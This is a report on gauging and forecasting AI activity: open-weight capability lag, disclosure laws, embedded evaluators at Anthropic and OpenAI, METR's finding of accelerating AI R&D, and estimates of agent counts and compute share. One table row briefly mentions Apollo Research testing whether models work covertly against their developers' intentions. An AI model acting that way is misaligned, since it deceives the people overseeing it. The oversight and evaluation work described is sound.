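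Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, and GLM 5.3 was the best open-weight model. It is also the model that broke into Firefox, so the public had access to that ability despite the lag of six or seven months.

These figures depend on which benchmarks the researchers use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with one fixed set, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Open and closed models may both score near the maximum on an old test, so the gap appears to have closed even if closed models are far ahead on newer tasks.

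A four-month lag leaves little time to make rules. If officials needed two months to test a new closed model and another two to impose a safeguard, open-weight developers would have caught up by the time it took effect. Officials would have seven months if the company used the model internally for three months before releasing it and they could test it from the start of that period.

The lag also affects how much protection compute limits provide. In the treaty example, it took three to six years before an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could train a dangerous model. But the same cluster has enough memory to hold a model of Kimi K2.6's size at 4 bits per weight. If a foreign company published the weights of a dangerous model, the cluster's owner could be running it within days. A government cannot prevent this by regulating only its own developers. On Raschka's measure, the Chinese model was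 nearly three months closer to the frontier than Amazon's, so restricting Amazon would not have kept the capability from the public.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Outsiders can test only the models they can access, so several laws require developers to report on their own work. California's SB 53 requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to publish a safety framework, which is their plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

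The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code also requires signatories to write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to manage the risk.

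The state laws mostly require documents rather than numbers. California's comes closest to covering internal use, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries need not include how many agents a company runs or how much compute they use. The EU Act requires developers to record the compute and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The code's documentation form also covers the computation needed for a standard amount of inference, which would help officials estimate token output from chip counts. None of the four laws requires regular public figures on a company's total inference or internal use.

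Incident reports are also limited because a company can report only what it notices. A company that monitors its agents badly may report fewer incidents than a more careful rival. Officials who treated the number of reports as a measure of danger would then wrongly conclude that the careful company was the more dangerous one.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers say they cannot simply publish the missing figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive data. The company has chosen to show such information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. In October it gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that they have company laptops,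 office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in a few fixed categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but the terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks and conditions for all four:

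| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, with restricted use of what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
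| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

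Anthropic has acknowledged the same lack of standards, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators either. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The money could buy a lot of expertise, but it ties some evaluators to a company they are supposed to judge. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the compute costs.

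### What insiders can see

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much researchers can learn with inside access to a company. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, they examined staffing, training compute and test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

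Chip counts could not have shown this speed-up in AI progress, and public test scores would have shown it less clearly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by normal progress. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. A lasting speed-up would also make fixed compute thresholds go out of date sooner.

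The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders cannot check much of this study because it gave Anthropic broader redaction rights than the October agreement did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. Anthropic refused, and White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

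Some redactions matter little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. METR found that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Checking companies against their hardware

All this evidence depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. The laws require reports, but much of their content comes from the companies' own records. A government that trained a model in secret would admit no assessors. Satellites can photograph its data centres without its consent, which is the best argument for continuing to count hardware.

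Officials can also use each kind of evidence to correct the other. If a company's declared training and inference would need far fewer chips than it seems to have, officials can ask what the rest are used for. An insider could settle questions that satellite images and sales records cannot, such as how much of Google's computing DeepMind uses.

Outside estimates of a company's computing are still coarse. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a lower bound of 842,000. If the central estimate was exactly right and the company had declared only 900,000, the declaration would not have looked suspicious because it fell within the interval. At 40% utilisation, the undeclared 290,000 could have performed 6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, more than Grok 4's entire training run. Hardware estimates can expose a company that hides most of its computing,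 but finding a single hidden training run requires detailed records or an insider.

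## Forecasting AI activity from several signals

Token counts, company accounts and test scores show what AI companies have already done. Forecasters often start from hardware instead, because chip companies plan their production well in advance. It is harder to estimate how much AI activity that hardware will support.

### From memory chips to AI agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. They started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. From projected memory shipments they calculated a number of chips, in GB300-equivalents, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run:

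**agents = GB300-equivalents × agents per GB300**

**agents per GB300 = tokens per second from one GB300 ÷ tokens per second each agent needs**

An agent is one continuously running session of a model. Agents using the most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and an employee works 40, this equals 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

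The highest figure is 57 times the lowest, mainly because the number of agents per chip varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures this number, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives results of 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. If each chip ran only one to five agents, the same chips would support only the lower totals. Such low rates are realistic, since the GB300 system in Nvidia's test with Kimi K3 handled only one request per chip.

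All these totals are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every chip ran agents nonstop, with none left for training or research. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware.

Equal hours also don't mean equal work. In a November 2026 study listed in its *Publications*, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee.

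Forecasts based on revenue also depend on which model the agents are assumed to use. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the AI industry's annualised revenue at about $90 billion. That would pay for 10.9 million agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro at $691 a month each, or about 310 million using DeepSeek V3.2 at $24 a month, though 01.me considers DeepSeek V3.2 too weak for the work.

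### How errors combine

In an invented example, a forecaster knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.3, the share of them that run agents to within a factor of 1.5, and the number of agents per chip to within a factor of 3. "Within a factor of 3" means the true value is probably between a third of the estimate and three times it.

If all three errors were as large as possible and pointed the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 5.9. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so the forecaster can add the squares of their logarithms instead:

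**ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.20**

The combined factor is therefore 3.3, and agents per chip account for 84% of the sum under the square root. Better information about each quantity would have very different effects:

| What the forecaster learns | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.3 |
| The exact number of chips | 3.2 |
| The exact number of chips and the exact share that runs agents | 3.0 |
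| Agents per chip to within 1.5 instead of 3 | 1.9 |

More accurate chip counts do little to improve a forecast when the main uncertainty is output per chip. Forecasters would learn more by finding out which models the chips will run, how long the inputs will be and how quickly the models must respond.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the median to 25% above it, and its interval for Google DeepMind spans a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. A factor of 3 for output per chip may be too small, since software alone can change output per chip by almost that much in six months.

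Many forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainties in several factors. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results forms the 90% interval. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate memory shipments, partly because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI models the switch from the H100 to the H200 by fitting a curve to six public data points, and includes the uncertainty in the simulation.

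A simulation that treats related errors as independent gives too narrow an interval. For example, a forecaster who overestimates the share of new chips in the world's stock will overestimate both the stock's total computing power and the number of agents per chip.

### When leading developers use most of the chips

Forecasts of frontier AI also depend on how much of the world's compute its developers get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually:

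**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t**

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Small changes in the growth rates shift these dates a lot. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the share would double in 18 months. If the two companies' compute grew 3.3-fold a year while the world's kept tripling, doubling would take more than seven years.

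Evidence from 2026 suggests the share is still rising, because both companies' compute spending is growing faster than the world's computing capacity grew in the latest year Li measured.

Chip sales could become a better proxy for frontier AI as the two companies' share of the world's AI chips grows. With a 20% share, they could double their compute by taking over chips from other users, without any rise in world sales. With an 80% share, taking over every remaining chip would increase their compute by only a quarter. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, which sales figures track fairly well. A forecaster would still need to know how the companies divided their chips between training, research and inference, and how much each chip produced.

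That growth would probably slow. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling compute each year, the industry must more than double capital spending every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1% of world output, would have to exceed $4 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it predates the autumn fall in AI shares.

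### Scoring past forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its hardware projections. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) later scored the scenario against events. The table also includes a short-term forecast by Epoch AI, which Bogaart and colleagues report:

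| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Growth of that stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
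| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

The forecast for OpenAI's compute combines Dean's estimate of 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 with a projection that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. The forecast was 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate, well within that estimate's uncertainty interval.

Dean's total for the world was just as close, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than 7 million, and Dean then underestimated growth. The errors may not cancel out in 2026. If the stock grows 2.6-fold that year, it will reach about 52 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

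Epoch AI's spending forecast was off by less than 1%, whereas assuming no change from the previous quarter would have been off by 10%. But the forecast covered only a few months ahead, and the companies involved announce their spending plans. Dean's forecast for 2026, made more than a year earlier, was $600 billion for all AI data centres. Bogaart and colleagues now expect $770 billion from the largest cloud companies alone, although some of that will be spent on things other than AI data centres.

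Power forecasts are harder to score because estimates of the current total differ. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the chips Epoch AI had counted needed over 10 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts capacity at the start of 2026 at about 30 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts before cooling. The lowest figure may cover little more than the chips, and the highest may include cooling and other overheads.

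The amount of hardware was a much worse guide to how developers used it. AI Futures Project found compute growth mostly on pace, but its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This guess was very uncertain because companies disclose little about training. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, also dates from 2025. The world's compute tripled that year, so a forecaster who assumed that the largest run would grow with it would probably have been wrong.

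AI Futures Project concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of the 15 concern compute, where the scenario did well. AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure, since most of its uncertainty about the future concerns "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you".

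Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which other forecasters made similar mistakes. They expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

The 65% figure soon became a poor guide to 2026. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, while Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Capability scores also rose faster than in 2025, although growth in computing capacity did not speed up.

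### Combining the signals

A forecaster can use hardware as a ceiling on AI activity, spending and tokens as readings of current use, and capability scores as a measure of the outcome. In late 2026 the signals were changing at very different rates:

| Role | Signal | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Computing capacity in 8-bit operations | 2.6-fold in a year |
| Ceiling | Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold in a year |
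| Current use | Spending on compute | About 4-fold a year at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI |
| Current use | Tokens on all Google's platforms | About 10-fold in the year to spring |
| Outcome | Record on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 20 points in a year, after about 12 in the previous eleven months |

A ceiling is most useful for ruling out forecasts, including long-term ones. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data centres will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. To check this, it estimates how many of ASML's most advanced chip-making machines will exist by then. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough from 2026 onwards for 390–430 gigawatts of data centres. The forecast is therefore physically possible, but one of 1,000 gigawatts would not be, because the machines could make enough chips for at most 870 even if all their capacity went to AI.

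Token use far below the estimated maximum doesn't prove that there is spare capacity. In spring 2026 companies were already rationing AI, although the world's token use was only a few per cent of what Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could have handled, according to Epoch AI's model. Forecasters should find out how the chips are being used before predicting a surplus.

Forecasts for 2027 differ in a similar way. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers' annualised revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But if just 20% of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6–5.3 trillion. At those prices, $1 trillion would pay for only 4–8% of the hardware's capacity.

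Token prices could fall, developers could keep more chips for their own research, new chips could sit unused until data centres are ready, or there could be a glut of chips. Falling chip rents would point to a glut. Falling token prices with steady rents would suggest that better software or models had made AI cheaper to run. If developers kept the chips for research, their compute spending would rise faster than their revenue. Giving each possibility its own forecast and probability would be better than averaging the two revenue forecasts, which would hide these differences.

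The chip figures did not predict the rise in capability scores. Developers might have found better methods, used more compute for each answer or moved more chips into training. METR had inside access to Anthropic, which allowed it to conclude that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise there. Forecasters without such access should at least stop assuming that last year's ratio of capability to compute still holds.

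Agreement between signals is reassuring only if they come from different evidence. If two independent estimates of the same quantity are each accurate to within a factor of 1.6, their average is accurate to within about 1.4. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute from power and from cloud spending are nearly independent. But its estimates of chip sales, chip ownership and memory shipments all use the same sales data, so an error in those data would affect all three.
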